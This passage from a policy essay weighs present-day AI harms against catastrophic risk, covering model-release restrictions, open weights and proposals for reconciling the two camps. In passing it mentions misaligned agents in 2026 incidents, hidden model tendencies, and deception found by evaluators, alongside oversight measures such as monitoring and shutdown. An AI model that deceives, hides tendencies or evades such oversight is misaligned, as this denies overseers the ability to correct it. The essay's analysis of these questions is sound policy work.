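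A shared remedy is not always the best purchase, either. In the earlier example, suppose that $10 million spent on logging removed 1% of the mundane loss and 0.05% of the exotic loss. It would save $10 million and $5 million, or $15 million in all, which is more than the research would save but less than the fraud controls would. Shared remedies are the best purchase when being general makes them only slightly less effective. Checking that an evaluation has no open internet connection probably qualifies, because the check is cheap and would have prevented several of the 2026 incidents.

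### Where the priorities conflict

The two priorities conflict most over whether governments should restrict powerful models or companies should release them. Hashim reported that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and officials were to approve access customer by customer during a preview. Concern about cyberattacks drove the decision, as it had when the government blocked an Anthropic model earlier that month. A month later, Transformer argued that Chinese companies risked spreading dangerous capabilities to criminals and other groups by regularly publishing their models' weights.

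People who worry about exotic failures have a further reason to restrict access to model weights. A developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers and switch it off. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can do neither, so a hidden tendency found later would remain in every copy.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting general tools burdens the companies that build them for harms that other people commit, and keeps the tools from people with good uses for them. Software that finds security flaws automatically has outperformed unaided humans for years. Although its makers published it freely, defenders gained a great deal from it because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies now need AI to test their own defences. The US government tried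 to restrict encryption because it feared helping criminals, but it backed down, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

The conflict over releasing models divides people who worry about present harms from one another, as well as from people who worry about catastrophe. The American restrictions of June 2026 concerned human misuse, which is a mundane cause. Open image-generation models also help people make sexual images of others without consent, so an advocate for those victims may favour restriction, while a hospital's security manager wants access.

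Delay has drawbacks of this sort too. If newer models keep behaving better than Mythos 5, Anthropic's customers will get those improvements later. Mathur reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the delay also gives Anthropic time to fix its flawed training tasks.

Some of Amodei's proposals for legislation would serve both priorities. Independent testing and outside evaluators with employee-like access could uncover bad security as readily as deception. His proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards is more contested, because Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification for that kind of precaution.

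They also explain why governments may choose restriction for the wrong reasons. The president's administration alone can issue an order to a few AI companies, whereas society-wide resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The order also puts the burden on companies that the public blames. Political effort is scarce, so one priority could displace the other here. A government that restricted a model might think it had dealt with AI risk and leave its hospitals as poorly defended as before.

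### Earlier attempts to reconcile the two camps

Researchers were trying to settle this dispute before ChatGPT existed. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and thought their dispute was not the best use of attention. He proposed dividing people instead by why they develop AI, with one faction made up of those who do it for intellectual reasons.

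In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that treating the two sets of concerns as separate was a mistake. People concerned with the distant future should care about the present because research directions, policies and collaborations that start now could shape long-term outcomes. People concerned with the present could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on the long term. The 2026 incidents support the first point fairly well, since the isolation and task-checking that developers neglected as routine matters turned out to affect how far misaligned agents could go.

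*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) contains the most developed proposal. It borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure without agreeing on why. The paper recommends such agreements when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example, because its drafters did not have to agree on where rights come from.

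Stix and Maas thought such agreements could cover norms for publishing risky research, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on systems that manipulate people. For instance, someone worried about today's surveillance and someone worried that a future regime might make its values permanent could both support limits on opaque systems that shape behaviour.

They supported the case for unity with two historical examples. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over nanotechnology reduced the whole field to a caricature. In their view, researchers missed a chance to promote its responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, persuaded officials and helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible. Two cases can't establish that unity caused the success.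 The missile scientists also shared a theory of nuclear deterrence, so they are a poor example of cooperation between people who disagree about fundamentals.

Stix and Maas warned that if researchers treated policymakers' attention as zero-sum, officials might come to see them as competing interest groups and discount them all. The exchange over the March 2023 pause letter, when critics cited in the letter publicly rejected its priorities, was close to what Stix and Maas had feared. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) took a different approach, describing ways in which existing AI could raise or lower the risk of extinction from other sources. On that view, work on some present harms is also work on preventing catastrophe, though it would be a stretch to say the same of all work on, for example, fabricated citations.

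Stix and Maas acknowledged that their solution was a stopgap. An agreement could break down once AI changed, because nobody would have worked out where it stopped applying. It could also settle on a principle too vague to act on, such as the idea that developers should be responsible, so they advised tying every agreement to a specific policy. Mandatory reporting seems a good candidate, because people who distrust the companies and people who fear their models can both want it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people on both sides of the "normal technology" debate already support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, and that the federal government has yet to act on any of them.
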